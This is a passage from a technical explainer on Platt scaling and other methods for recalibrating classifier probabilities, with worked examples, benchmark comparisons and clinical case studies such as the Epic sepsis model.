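target for a positive = (N₊ + 1) / (N₊ + 2)

target for a negative = 1 / (N₋ + 2).

With 100 positives and 900 negatives, the target is 101/102 (0.990) for positives and 1/902 (0.0011) for negatives. The formula comes from Bayes' rule. If all rates of an event are considered equally likely at first, and the event then happens in all of N trials, the probability that it happens next time is (N + 1) / (N + 2), which is slightly below 1.

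Softening the targets matters most when the calibration set is small and the scores separate the classes. Suppose all ten positives score 1 and all ten negatives score −1. With targets of 1 and 0, the slope a grows without limit during fitting, as it does on any separable data. With softened targets of 11/12 and 1/12, the best fit is a = 2.40 and b = 0, which gives cautious probabilities of 91.7% and 8.3%.

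### Why the fit needs new cases

Training a support vector machine leaves many of its training cases with scores of exactly 1 or −1. Scores on new cases do not cluster at those values, so a curve fitted to the training scores is misleading for new cases.

Platt scaling has no effect on an ordinary logistic regression if it is fitted on the model's own training data, however overconfident the model is on new cases. On that data, the model's calibration slope is always 1 and its average prediction always equals the observed event rate, so the fit returns a = 1 and b = 0.

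Platt considered three ways to avoid fitting the curve to scores from cases the classifier was trained on. Leaving out one case at a time and retraining takes a lot of computation. Holding back 30% of the data for the curve is simple but leaves fewer cases for training. Three-fold cross-validation uses every case both to train the classifier and to fit the curve.

Current software uses cross-validation. By default, scikit-learn's *sklearn/calibration.py* (the July 2026 version) splits the data into five parts, fits five models, each with its own curve, and averages their probabilities. An alternative setting fits one curve to the pooled held-out scores and one model to all the data. According to scikit-learn's guide, the averaged version should be slightly more accurate and the single version faster.

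The code stops with an error if either class has fewer cases than there are parts. With 1,000 cases and a base rate of 0.5%, the data would pass this check with five parts, but each of the five curves would depend on one positive, whose softened target would be only 2/3.

### Finding the best a and b

Lin, Lin and Weng (2007), in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, showed that Platt's published procedure could go wrong and wrote a replacement. They began with the shape of F. Its slopes in the two directions are

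∂F/∂a = Σ sᵢ(pᵢ − tᵢ) and ∂F/∂b = Σ (pᵢ − tᵢ),

where sᵢ is the score of case i. At the lowest point both are zero, so the average prediction equals the average target. The curvature depends on the weights wᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) through the quantity

(Σ sᵢ²wᵢ)(Σ wᵢ) − (Σ sᵢwᵢ)².

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is never negative, and it is zero only if all the scores are equal. F is therefore convex, so a search cannot get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global minimum.

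Newton's method suits such a surface. At the current a and b, it approximates F by a parabola with the same slope and curvature, then moves to the parabola's lowest point. If F does not fall by enough, the algorithm halves the step and tries again, which is called backtracking. Lin and colleagues also add 10⁻¹² to the curvature so that the step exists even when all the scores are equal. They prove that the procedure always reaches the best solution. Platt had used a simplified Levenberg–Marquardt method, which mixes Newton steps with plain downhill steps, but his rule for choosing the mix did not guarantee reaching the best solution.

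The table shows the algorithm applied to Model 2's log-odds, with targets of 1 and 0 and without the tiny constant. The algorithm starts at a = 0 and b = ln(100/900), which gives every case a predicted probability of 10%, the base rate.

| Newton steps taken | a | b | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2.197 | 0.3251 |
| 1 | 1.290 | −1.079 | 0.2718 |
| 2 | 0.687 | −2.202 | 0.2239 |
| 3 | 0.981 | −2.142 | 0.2133 |
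| 4 | 0.999 | −2.195 | 0.2132 |
| Solution | 1 | −2.197 | 0.2132 |

The first step overshoots, but the loss falls each time, so the algorithm never has to halve a step. (The final b equals the starting b only because Model 2 multiplies the odds by 9 and the base-rate odds happen to be 1 to 9.)

Lin and colleagues also corrected faults in Platt's pseudocode. When the code recalculated F, it used the last case's target for every case. It also suffered from rounding errors. With a score of 1, A = −64 and B = 0, the probability p is so close to 1 that double precision rounds it to 1, so the code computes 1 − p as 0 instead of about 1.6 × 10⁻²⁸. The code then needs the logarithm of 0, which Platt's workaround set to −200. Large values of Af + B could also overflow the exponential function.

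Rewriting the loss avoids both numerical problems. With z = a × score + b, the loss for one case is

ln(1 + exp(−z)) + (1 − t)z if z is 0 or more, and ln(1 + exp(z)) − tz if z is negative.

Neither version contains 1 − p, and the exponent is never positive.

To compare the algorithms, Lin and colleagues corrected the bug in Platt's version and ran both on 110 fitting problems from each of two public datasets. On sonar data, both reached the same solution in just under six steps on average. On space shuttle data, Platt's version produced an average of 589 overflow errors per problem, while the new algorithm produced none. Platt's version also ended at a slightly worse average loss, 158.62 against 157.83. LIBSVM, a widely used support vector machine library, has included the new algorithm since version 2.6.

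### Repairing Models 2 and 3

Model 2 adds 2.197 to every correct log-odds, as training on balanced data would, so the fit gives a = 1 and b = −2.197. Model 3 doubles every correct log-odds, so the fit gives a = 0.5 and b = 0.

| Group | Model 2 log-odds | After subtracting 2.197 | Model 3 log-odds | After halving | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.69 | −3.89 | −7.78 | −3.89 | 2% |
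| B | 0.30 | −1.90 | −3.80 | −1.90 | 13% |
| C | 2.60 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 60% |

Both models now give Model 1's predictions. The correction is exact because both errors are linear on the log-odds scale and the example has no sampling error.

Softened targets would make little difference here. For Model 2 they give a = 0.985 and b = −2.19, with corrected probabilities of 2.1%, 13.1% and 59.4%. Chance would matter more in a real calibration set of 1,000 such cases, where the fitted a would usually fall within 0.15 of the ideal value and b within 0.28. Group B's corrected probability would usually fall between 10% and 16%. Estimating it from Group B's 200 cases alone would give a wider range, from 8% to 18%. The fitted curve is more precise because it uses all 1,000 cases, but that gain depends on the curve having the right shape.

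Model 3 has b = 0 even though its calibration intercept is +1.08, because the calibration intercept is the best shift when the slope is fixed at 1, while Platt scaling fits a and b together. Using a published slope and calibration intercept as a and b would therefore give the wrong answer. For Model 3, a = 0.5 with b = 1.08 would raise group B's predicted probability to 31%.

When a is positive, Platt scaling preserves the ranking of the predictions, so all three models keep their AUROC of 0.863. Of the three parts of the Brier score, only the reliability penalty changes. It falls to 0 for the two miscalibrated models, which lowers their Brier scores from 0.123 and 0.064 to 0.060. Decisions also improve, with Model 2's net benefit at a 20% threshold rising from 0.0325 to 0.050.

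A negative *a* would reverse the ranking and turn an AUROC of 0.863 into 0.137. This can happen if someone has swapped the labels, or if a weak model is calibrated on a very small dataset. Some implementations force *a* to be positive, which hides the problem. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026), for example, describes writing *a* as e raised to a fitted number, which is always positive. The algorithm of Lin and colleagues has no such restriction, so its users should check the sign.

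### When the curve has the right shape

Bayes' rule shows which scores suit a straight line. The odds for a case with score s are the base-rate odds times the likelihood ratio of that score. Suppose the scores of positives follow a normal distribution with mean m₁, those of negatives follow one with mean m₀, and both have the same variance v. If the base rate is π, the log-odds are

ln(π / (1 − π)) + [(s − m₀)² − (s − m₁)²] / (2v).

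The two s² terms cancel, which leaves a straight line in s with

a = (m₁ − m₀) / v and b = ln(π / (1 − π)) − (m₁² − m₀²) / (2v).

With class means of 1 and −1, a variance of 1 and a base rate of 10%, a is 2 and b is −2.197. *Beta calibration* (Kull, Silva Filho and Flach, 2017) gives this derivation for equally common classes. The base rate appears only in b, so if only the base rate changes, b must change but a stays the same.

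Normal scores are enough to justify the sigmoid, but they aren't required. Platt saw that the scores in his data were far from normal and looked exponential, and the logarithm of the ratio of two exponential curves is also a straight line.

If the variances differ, the s² terms no longer cancel, and the log-odds contain the term

[1 / (2v₀) − 1 / (2v₁)] × s².

If the positives in the last example have a variance of 4, with the means and base rate unchanged, the log-odds become 0.375s² + 1.25s − 2.515. The risk is lowest, at 2.8%, for a score of −1.67, and rises to 5.3% at a score of −3, because the positives are more spread out and so make up a larger share of very low scores. A Platt curve cannot reproduce this reversal. Platt knew of this behaviour from the earlier method that fitted a separate Gaussian to each class, and considered it a flaw of that method.

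Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, show that the problem arises even for logistic regression, the model that Platt scaling most resembles. If the inputs are normally distributed in each class but with different spreads, the model's log-odds are also normal in each class, with different variances. The right correction is then quadratic in the log-odds, and it is a straight line only when the variances match. According to scikit-learn's guide, the variances often differ in highly imbalanced problems.

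Berta and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice on 104 two-class datasets, with seven kinds of model and three data splits for each. Fitting a and b to the log-odds lowered the Brier score by an average of 0.0026, and fitting a squared term as well lowered it by 0.0034 in total. The log loss fell by 0.0154 and 0.0181 respectively. The quadratic version ranked significantly better across the datasets, but the straight line achieved about three-quarters of its gain in Brier score. With small calibration sets, the two did about equally well. A quadratic curve can also reverse direction, as in the example above, and so change the ranking of the predictions.

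### A guarantee for models with many inputs

Li and Sur proved in 2025 that Platt scaling can correct the overconfidence of logistic regression with many inputs relative to the number of training cases as well as any method that uses only the model's score.

Under the conditions of their theorem, Platt scaling approaches the best possible rule for turning the score into a probability, meaning the one with the smallest expected distance from the true probabilities. This holds for squared error, for the distance that corresponds to log loss, and for any other Bregman divergence. The resulting probabilities are also calibrated.

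The conditions are demanding. The inputs must be normally distributed, and the true risk must depend on a single weighted sum of them. The curve that converts this sum to a risk must be a cumulative normal curve, possibly shifted or stretched, and the Platt step must also use a cumulative normal curve. The proof relies mainly on this choice of curve. Errors in the fitted weights add normally distributed noise to each score, and averaging a cumulative normal curve over normal noise gives a flatter cumulative normal curve, which a new a and b can reproduce exactly. The logistic curve is close enough to the cumulative normal that the result should hold approximately for it.

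The calibration set must also grow without limit while the training set stays fixed. In a simulation with 1,000 training cases and 2,000 inputs, Platt scaling failed to calibrate the model with 100 calibration cases but succeeded with 20,000. The constants fitted to the larger set were 0.340 and −0.152, reasonably close to the theoretical 0.299 and −0.160.

Smaller calibration sets still helped in six further tests, which combined real inputs, such as images and chemical data, with simulated outcomes. The expected calibration error ranged from 0.124 to 0.170 before correction, from 0.024 to 0.093 with 100 calibration cases, and from 0.018 to 0.068 with 500. Real outcomes could be harder to correct, because Li and Sur simulated theirs from the kind of model that the theorem assumes.

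### Log-odds or probabilities as input

Most classifiers today output a probability, and users can easily feed it into Platt's formula as the score. The formula then becomes log-odds = a × p + b. To leave a well-calibrated model's predictions unchanged, a × p + b would have to equal ln(p / (1 − p)) for every p, which is impossible because ln(p / (1 − p)) is not linear in p. Kull and colleagues and *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) both make this point. Using the log-odds as the score avoids the problem, since a = 1 and b = 0 then leave every prediction unchanged.

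The table shows the best fits for the running example with each kind of input.

| Input to the fit | Group A (true risk 2%) | Group B (13%) | Group C (60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of any of the three models | 2.0% | 13.0% | 60.0% |
| Model 1's probabilities | 3.4% | 6.8% | 62.3% |
| Model 2's probabilities | 1.7% | 15.3% | 57.5% |
| Model 3's probabilities | 4.3% | 4.8% | 60.5% |

Model 1 was perfect before the fit, but afterwards its prediction for group B is about half the true risk. Users with a 10% threshold would stop acting on group B, and their net benefit would fall from 0.062 to 0.056. The fitted curve (a = 6.63, b = −3.47) outputs at least 3%, even for an input of 0. Model 3 has the worst result because it gives groups A and B probabilities of 0.04% and 2.2%, which are very close on the probability scale. Model 2 is roughly right after the fit because its probabilities are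 spread across the scale and the correction they need is close to an S-shaped curve.

Silva Filho and colleagues warn that Platt scaling will decalibrate a classifier that is already calibrated. This is true when the inputs are probabilities, but when they are log-odds, the only decalibration comes from sampling error in a and b. Published conclusions about "Platt scaling" may therefore concern two different procedures, and readers need to check which one a study used.

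The choice is easy to miss in software. In scikit-learn, the Platt option uses a model's raw decision score if there is one and otherwise uses its probabilities unchanged, as with random forests and naive Bayes classifiers. The library's separate temperature scaling option does convert probabilities to logarithms first. Users who want the log-odds version of Platt scaling for models without a decision score have to compute ln(p / (1 − p)) themselves and fit a logistic regression to it. With neural networks, developers can usually take the log-odds from the network before its final step.

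The conversion fails for predictions of exactly 0 or 1, whose log-odds are infinite. A random forest can produce these when all its trees agree. Berta and colleagues cap the log-odds at about ±90, which keeps the arithmetic finite but can still distort the fit. At a = 1, one positive case with log-odds of −90 adds 90 to the total log loss, compared with 213 for all 1,000 cases in the running example. The fit would flatten the whole curve to reduce the loss on that one case. Capping probabilities at 0.1% and 99.9% keeps the log-odds within ±6.9 but removes the differences among predictions beyond each limit.

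## How Platt scaling compares with other recalibration methods

Platt scaling fits a straight line on the log-odds scale. Other recalibration methods fit simpler or more flexible maps from old predictions to new ones, and the more flexible ones need more labelled cases. In the table, x is the model's log-odds for a case and p is its predicted probability. The last column shows which of the running example's two faulty models each method can repair.

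| Method | New log-odds, or shape of the map | Numbers to fit | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept-only shift | x + b | 1 | Model 2 |
| Temperature scaling | x / T | 1 | Model 3 |
| Platt scaling | a × x + b | 2 | Both |
| Beta calibration | a × ln p − b × ln(1 − p) + c | 3 | Both |
| Isotonic regression | Any non-decreasing step function | One per step | Both |
| Venn–Abers predictors | Two isotonic fits per new case, combined | One per step | Both, almost exactly |

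### Maps with one parameter

An intercept-only shift adds the calibration intercept to every log-odds, which is enough to recalibrate Model 2. For Model 3, the shift of +1.08 corrects the average prediction but also raises group C's prediction from 69% to 87%, further from the group's actual positive rate of 60%. The Brier score worsens from 0.064 to 0.069, even though log loss, which the fit minimises, falls from 0.282 to 0.268.

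Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues describe as a one-parameter variant of Platt scaling, corrects Model 3. But it never moves a prediction across 50%, so it cannot lower all of Model 2's predicted risks. The best temperature for Model 2 is 0.85, which gives predictions of 12%, 59% and 95% and lowers the Brier score only from 0.123 to 0.122.

*The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), an audit of models that predict which customers will leave a telecoms company, found the same weakness in tree ensembles trained with class weights. Temperature scaling failed to correct them, while Platt scaling halved the expected calibration error (ECE) of the two worst-calibrated models. The audit attributes the failure to predictions that form two separate clusters. Class weights also shift the log-odds in one direction, as in Model 2, and temperature scaling could not undo that shift however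 the predictions were distributed.

### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression uses the curve of a CORP diagram as a recalibration map. It runs the same pool-adjacent-violators algorithm on the calibration set, with the same assumption that the true risk never falls as the prediction rises, and assigns the resulting frequencies to new cases. The table shows the algorithm applied to eight calibration cases.

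| Prediction | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pool 0.20 and 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Add 0.45 to the pool | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pool 0.60 and 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The last row is the recalibration map. A new case with a prediction of 0.25 gets 33%, one with 0.03 gets 0%, and one with 0.95 gets 100%. The method is weak at the extremes. The 0% here is based on only two negatives, which is hardly enough evidence. Whenever the lowest-scoring calibration cases are all negative, isotonic regression gives every new case in that range a risk of exactly 0, and a single positive among those new cases makes the log loss infinite.

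The flat stretches also erase any real difference in risk between cases at 0.20 and 0.45, because both get the same new probability. Centred isotonic regression reduces this loss by placing each pool's frequency at the pool's average prediction and joining the points with straight lines.

### Beta calibration

Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds of low and high predictions by the same factor, while beta calibration uses a separate factor for each end, a for low predictions and b for high ones. For predictions near 0, ln(1 − p) is almost zero, so the new log-odds are roughly a × ln p + c. For predictions near 1, ln p is almost zero, so the new log-odds are roughly −b × ln(1 − p) + c. With a = 0.5, b = 1 and c = 0, a prediction of 1% becomes 9% and a prediction of 90% stays at about 90%. That map would suit a model that is overconfident only about its low risks.

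Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017) derive the formula in *Beyond sigmoids* much as one derives Platt's line from normally distributed scores. They assume that the predictions within each class follow a beta distribution, which belongs to a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The ratio of the two classes' curves is a constant times p^a / (1 − p)^b, and its logarithm gives the formula. To fit it, an analyst runs an ordinary logistic regression with two inputs, ln p and −ln(1 − p). If either coefficient is negative, the recalibrated probability would not always rise with p, so the analyst sets that coefficient to zero and refits.

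When a equals b, the formula reduces to Platt scaling on the log-odds. When a and b are both 1 and c is 0, it leaves every prediction unchanged, which Platt's curve on raw probabilities cannot do.

Kull and colleagues tested seven classifiers on 41 public datasets. Beta calibration did significantly better than Platt scaling for four of the seven on both log loss and the Brier score, and no other method significantly outperformed it for any classifier. On a dataset of 155 hepatitis patients, for example, a boosting model had a log loss of 0.805 before recalibration, 0.431 after isotonic regression, 0.411 after Platt scaling and 0.392 after beta calibration. Part of Platt scaling's disadvantage came from using probabilities as its input in these tests. Kull and colleagues also tested beta calibration with a equal to b, but the full three-parameter version was the best or statistically tied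 for best in every comparison. This supports including the third parameter but does not show that it always helps.

### Venn–Abers predictors

Venn–Abers predictors deal with the overconfident extremes of isotonic regression. For each new case, the method adds that case to the calibration set twice, once with the label 0 and once with the label 1, and runs an isotonic regression each time. The two fits give the new case two probabilities, p₀ and p₁, which users usually merge into one:

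p = p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁).

Suppose we add a new case with a prediction of 0.95 to the eight calibration cases above. If its label is 0, the algorithm pools it with the positive at 0.90, so p₀ is 1/2. If its label is 1, p₁ is 1. These merge to a probability of 67%, while isotonic regression gives 100%. For a new case at 0.03, p₀ is 0 and p₁ is 1/3, which merge to 25%, while isotonic regression gives 0%.

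The interval from p₀ to p₁ shows how much one extra label would change the estimate, which is much less than the total uncertainty. Group B in the running example has 26 positives among 200 cases, so one more case gives a p₀ of 26/201 (12.9%) and a p₁ of 27/201 (13.4%). The interval is half a percentage point wide, while sampling error alone makes group B's true risk uncertain by about five points either way. Manokhin and Grønhaug therefore go too far in writing that the interval is guaranteed to contain the true probability when cases are independent and come from the same population.

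The method is also slower, because it needs two fits for every prediction. In Manokhin and Grønhaug's benchmark, it raised prediction time by about 140% on average.

### How much data each method needs

Each fitted parameter adds noise, which raises the expected log loss on new cases by about 1 / (2n) if the map has the right shape and the number of calibration cases, n, is large. Platt scaling's two parameters therefore add about 0.001 with 1,000 cases and 0.01 with 100. Model 3's overconfidence adds 0.069 and Model 2's overestimation adds 0.203, so Platt scaling would improve either model even with a small calibration set. Isotonic regression adds more noise because it estimates each step from that step's cases alone.

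Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana compared Platt scaling with isotonic regression in 2005. They trained models on 4,000 cases from each of eight problems, recalibrated them with between 32 and 8,192 further cases, and compared squared errors. Platt scaling beat isotonic regression for all nine learning methods they plotted when there were fewer than about 200 to 1,000 calibration cases, depending on the learning method. With 1,000 or more, isotonic regression always did at least as well. It did better for naive Bayes, whose distortion cannot be corrected by a sigmoid applied to its probabilities. For boosted trees and support vector machines, which a sigmoid suits, the two methods performed almost identically with large calibration sets.

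The crossover at 1,000 cases is an average over problems with base rates from 3% to 53%. At a 3% base rate, 1,000 cases include only 30 positives, so isotonic regression will probably need more cases when events are rare. Kull and colleagues also found that isotonic regression's ranking on log loss improved with dataset size for all seven classifiers, though the correlation was close to zero for three of them.

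Neural networks, bagged trees and logistic regression were already close to calibrated in the 2005 experiments, so neither method helped them much at any calibration set size, and recalibration did some harm when the set was small.

### Two large benchmarks

Manokhin and Grønhaug ran the broadest test across kinds of classifier, comparing five calibrators on 21 classifiers and 30 two-class tabular datasets. They used five-fold cross-validation and drew each calibration set from the training folds.

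| Method | Average change in log loss | How often log loss improved |
|---|---|---|
| Venn–Abers | −14.17% | 63.2% |
| Beta calibration | −13.7% | 67.1% |
| Platt scaling | −9.75% | 49.8% |

Platt scaling produced a sizeable average gain but helped in only about half of the instances. A minority of badly calibrated classifiers probably gained a lot while many others lost a little. Isotonic regression cut the Brier score by an average of 3.74% but slightly raised log loss, as expected from a method that outputs probabilities of exactly 0 and 1. The fifth calibrator, Pearsonify, a recent package that builds intervals around predictions, made log loss much worse.

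Recalibration seldom helped strong models. CatBoost, TabICL (a foundation model for tables) and the explainable boosting machine (an additive tree-based model) all ranked better on log loss without recalibration than with it. TabPFN was an exception and ranked better with beta calibration.

These results mix the effects of recalibration and training set size, because the uncalibrated classifier was trained on all the training cases, while the recalibrated one gave some up for the calibration set. If CatBoost's log loss rises, the cause may be the map, the smaller training set, or both. Manokhin and Grønhaug acknowledge this problem, which their design cannot resolve. The design does show whether a developer with a fixed supply of labelled cases should set some aside for recalibration. Testing whether the map itself helped would also require scoring the uncalibrated classifier trained on the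 reduced set. The study also has no tests of statistical significance, so the small gap between Venn–Abers and beta calibration may be chance.

*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) avoids the confound by keeping each trained model fixed and comparing its Brier score on the test set before and after recalibration. The benchmark includes 1,159 two-class experiments, nearly all on tabular data. Averaged over three groups of experiments, quadratic scaling, Platt scaling on the log-odds, and beta calibration performed best. In 832 experiments with mostly older kinds of model, even the best methods beat their competitors only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for no recalibration. Recalibration made a bigger difference for newer tabular models and for image classifiers.

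Applying Platt scaling to raw probabilities made the older models worse on the whole. This may help explain why the method was about as likely to help as to hurt in the other benchmark. Manokhin and Grønhaug describe Platt's input there as the classifier's uncalibrated score, which for most of their classifiers could well be a probability.

The two benchmarks disagree about Venn–Abers, which barely improved on the uncalibrated tabular models in *CalArena*. The choice of models probably explains much of the disagreement. Manokhin and Grønhaug used untuned classifiers, including nearest-neighbour and naive Bayes models that did worse than a constant prediction, so recalibration had a lot of room to improve them. They also emphasized log loss, which favours methods that keep predictions away from 0 and 1. *CalArena* used tuned models and the Brier score.

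Berta and colleagues also explain why some methods look better on ECE than they are. Methods that sort predictions into bins did well on ECE, which also uses bins, but often worsened the Brier score because they erased differences between cases in the same bin. Isotonic regression ranked best on four of the five models in the customer-churn audit, but that result deserves some caution if it rests mainly on ECE.

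### Recalibrating donor-kidney models

Many developers have a few hundred cases for calibration, as did Schliephacke, Schult and colleagues (2026) in *Predicting Donor Kidney Discard Using Machine Learning*. Using data on 4,080 deceased organ donors in Germany, they fitted six models on 2,773 donors, recalibrated them on 490 and tested them on 817. The positive class was donors with at least one kidney transplanted, about 77% of the total. In the calibration set, 111 donors had both kidneys discarded.

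| Model | Slope before | Slope after Platt scaling | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.13 | 0.98 | 0.174 | 0.163 |
| Random forest | 1.82 | 0.88 | 0.133 | 0.122 |
| XGBoost | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.129 | 0.124 |
| Logistic regression | 1.02 | 1.00 | Changed by at most 0.001 | |

The decision tree was severely overconfident because each of its predictions rests on the few donors in one leaf. The forest was underconfident. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana explain that a forest can predict 0 only if every tree does, so any noise in the trees pushes the average towards the middle. After Platt scaling, the slopes of all six models lay between 0.79 and 1.00.

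XGBoost's calibration intercept moved from 0.54 to −0.17, but its slope did not improve. One possible reason is that the same 490 donors had also been used to decide when to stop its training, so its predictions may have been better for them than for new donors.

The logistic regression needed no recalibration, and Platt scaling moved its intercept from −0.01 to −0.14, making the predicted odds of transplantation about 15% too high. With 490 donors and models of this quality, the fitted shift has a standard error of about 0.13, so noise alone would produce an error of that size. All six models had slightly negative intercepts after Platt scaling, but they shared the same calibration and test donors, and therefore much of the sampling error.

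Isotonic regression overfitted, with slopes between 0.51 and 0.83, and its Brier score was never better than Platt scaling's. Temperature scaling worked for the forest and for an average of four models, but it left XGBoost with an intercept of 0.49 and the decision tree with an intercept of 0.87 and a slope of 0.47.

### Why the balanced Brier score rose

Schliephacke and colleagues also reported a balanced Brier score, the average of the separate scores for positives and negatives. Platt scaling worsened this score for every model, by between 0.005 and 0.032, while the ordinary Brier score improved or barely changed.

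Giving the two classes equal weight favours predictions that would be right in a population where half the donors were positive, which is also why the sum of the two class scores was better for Model 2 than for Model 1. For a donor with a true 77% chance of transplantation, a prediction of 50% gives the best expected balanced score. Before recalibration, the forest and XGBoost underestimated the chance of transplantation, which put their predictions closer to the ones that score best. Correcting the underestimates therefore raised the balanced score, and a higher score is worse.

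The balanced score is therefore not a fair test of recalibration. Among the five better models, the logistic regression had the worst balanced score before any recalibration, although it was the only one already well calibrated. Schliephacke and colleagues knew about this bias and judged calibration by the slope, the intercept and the reliability plots instead. They recommend recalibrating selectively and using Platt scaling when data are scarce.

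### When recalibration is worth its cost

Recalibration helps only if the error it corrects is larger than the noise it adds. Suppose that in the running example a model's odds are 10% too high. That error raises log loss by only about 0.0003, so an intercept-only shift would need more than about 1,800 calibration cases before it could be expected to reduce log loss, and Platt scaling would need about 3,600. For a decision tree with a slope of 0.13, a few hundred cases are plenty.

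With cross-validation, developers can recalibrate a model without giving up much training data. In their earlier study, Berta and colleagues fitted each map to the pooled held-out predictions from eight-fold cross-validation. They had also used those predictions to choose the models' settings, which saves data but can make the predictions look slightly better than they are.

For a calibration set of a few hundred cases, Platt scaling on the log-odds is a sensible first choice, and beta calibration is a reasonable alternative if the two ends of the reliability diagram need different corrections. With several thousand cases and a good number of positives, isotonic regression or a smoother variant of it is safe enough to try. If the only known fault is that the average predicted probability is wrong, adding a constant to the log-odds is simpler than any of these methods.

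### Checking the result on new cases

Calibration must be checked on cases that were not used for training, early stopping, fitting the recalibration map or choosing between maps. The calibration set is unsuitable because Platt scaling is itself a logistic regression, so its calibration slope and intercept look perfect on the cases used to fit it.

The analyst computes the Brier score or log loss on those new cases before and after recalibration and compares the values. A map applied to a finished model cannot add resolution, so any improvement in the expected score must come from better calibration, as Berta and colleagues point out. The difference also includes any loss from useful distinctions that the map discards. Replacing every prediction with the base rate would do well on ECE but would fail this check for any model that ranks cases usefully.

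The difference needs a confidence interval, which an analyst can get by bootstrapping the test cases. If Platt scaling corrected Model 3's calibration perfectly, the Brier score would fall by 0.0035. With 1,000 test cases, the 95% interval for that improvement would run from about 0.001 to 0.006. With 200, it would include zero, and the analyst could not distinguish a perfect correction from none. The slope, the intercept and a reliability diagram then show which errors remain. If some training cases were set aside for recalibration, the fairest comparison is with the original model trained on all of them, since the developer would otherwise use that model.

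Kull and colleagues test whether a model needs recalibration by fitting a beta calibration map to labelled cases, measuring the area between the map and the diagonal, and comparing that area with those a perfectly calibrated model would produce by chance. The area weights every part of the scale equally, including parts where the model makes no predictions. If nearly all of a model's predicted risks lie below 10%, most of the area comes from extrapolation, and the change in Brier score or log loss is a better guide.

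## When recalibration does not repair the probabilities

Platt scaling, isotonic regression and beta calibration take a case's score as their only input, and in normal use they never give a higher-scoring case a lower probability. They also learn from labelled cases that came from one population at one time. Some errors are beyond the reach of any such map. (A small calibration set or a curve of the wrong shape can spoil the result too, but more cases or a better curve will fix that.)

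### Scores that barely separate the cases

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software to hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model. It gives inpatients a risk score from 0 to 100 and alerts staff when the score passes a level the hospital has chosen. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan, 6.6% of which involved sepsis, and found an AUROC of 0.63. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports that, at an alert score of 6, the model caught 33% of the sepsis cases and 12% of the patients with an alert had sepsis.

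Those figures imply that about 5% of the patients without an alert had sepsis. A perfectly recalibrated alert would therefore assign each patient a risk of either 12% or 5%, compared with a base rate of 6.6%. Those probabilities would be correct, but their Brier skill score would be only about 1%. Using the whole range of scores would help a little. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread in patients with and without sepsis, calibrated risks would lie between about 2% and 14% for 95% of patients, and about two patients in 1,000 would reach 20%.

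A score can also rank cases in the wrong order. Suppose a model scored the running example's group A above group B. The best never-decreasing map would give both groups their pooled frequency, 40 / 900, or 4.4%. Users with a 10% threshold would then not act on group B, and their net benefit would fall from 0.062 to 0.056.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, traces the model's weak performance to its training labels. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, so the model learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. The Michigan team excluded scores from after a clinician had acted. Performance was similar at other hospitals. Patel and colleagues pooled results from 11 sites and got an AUROC of 0.65, with individual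 sites ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* found that random alerts in two county emergency departments would have had a specificity similar to the model's.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, built from boosted trees, which hospitals can tune on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The improvement came from using a different model, and recalibrating the old scores could not have matched it. As of August 2025, Epic counted 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals in total, using the new version and more than 100 organisations still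 using the old one.

The new scores still need local calibration. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set its alert threshold at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta had to set its threshold at 37. Between 13% and 26% of the patients above the local threshold had sepsis.

The risk that a score represents also depends on the time period. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new version without local tuning on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. At an alert score of 25, 14.5% of the flagged patients developed sepsis during the stay. When they instead checked, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the figure was about 4%, and the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62. A map fitted to whole stays would therefore overstate the risk for the next eight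 hours more than threefold. The tuned versions at the four health systems did better over a short period, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours.

### A lower base rate

Suppose a hospital uses Model 1 on a new population where 2% of cases are positive instead of 10%. If positive and negative cases each look the same as before, the odds formula from the section on class imbalance applies. The base-rate odds have fallen from 1/9 to 1/49, so every case's odds need multiplying by 9/49, or 0.184. Group C's odds fall from 1.5 to 0.276, a probability of 21.6%, but Model 1 still predicts 60%.

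Model 1's AUROC is still 0.863, because the score distributions within each class have not changed. But its average prediction is now 7.4%, and a user with a 10% threshold would act on group B, where the true risk has dropped to 2.7%. That user would do worse than one who acted on nobody.

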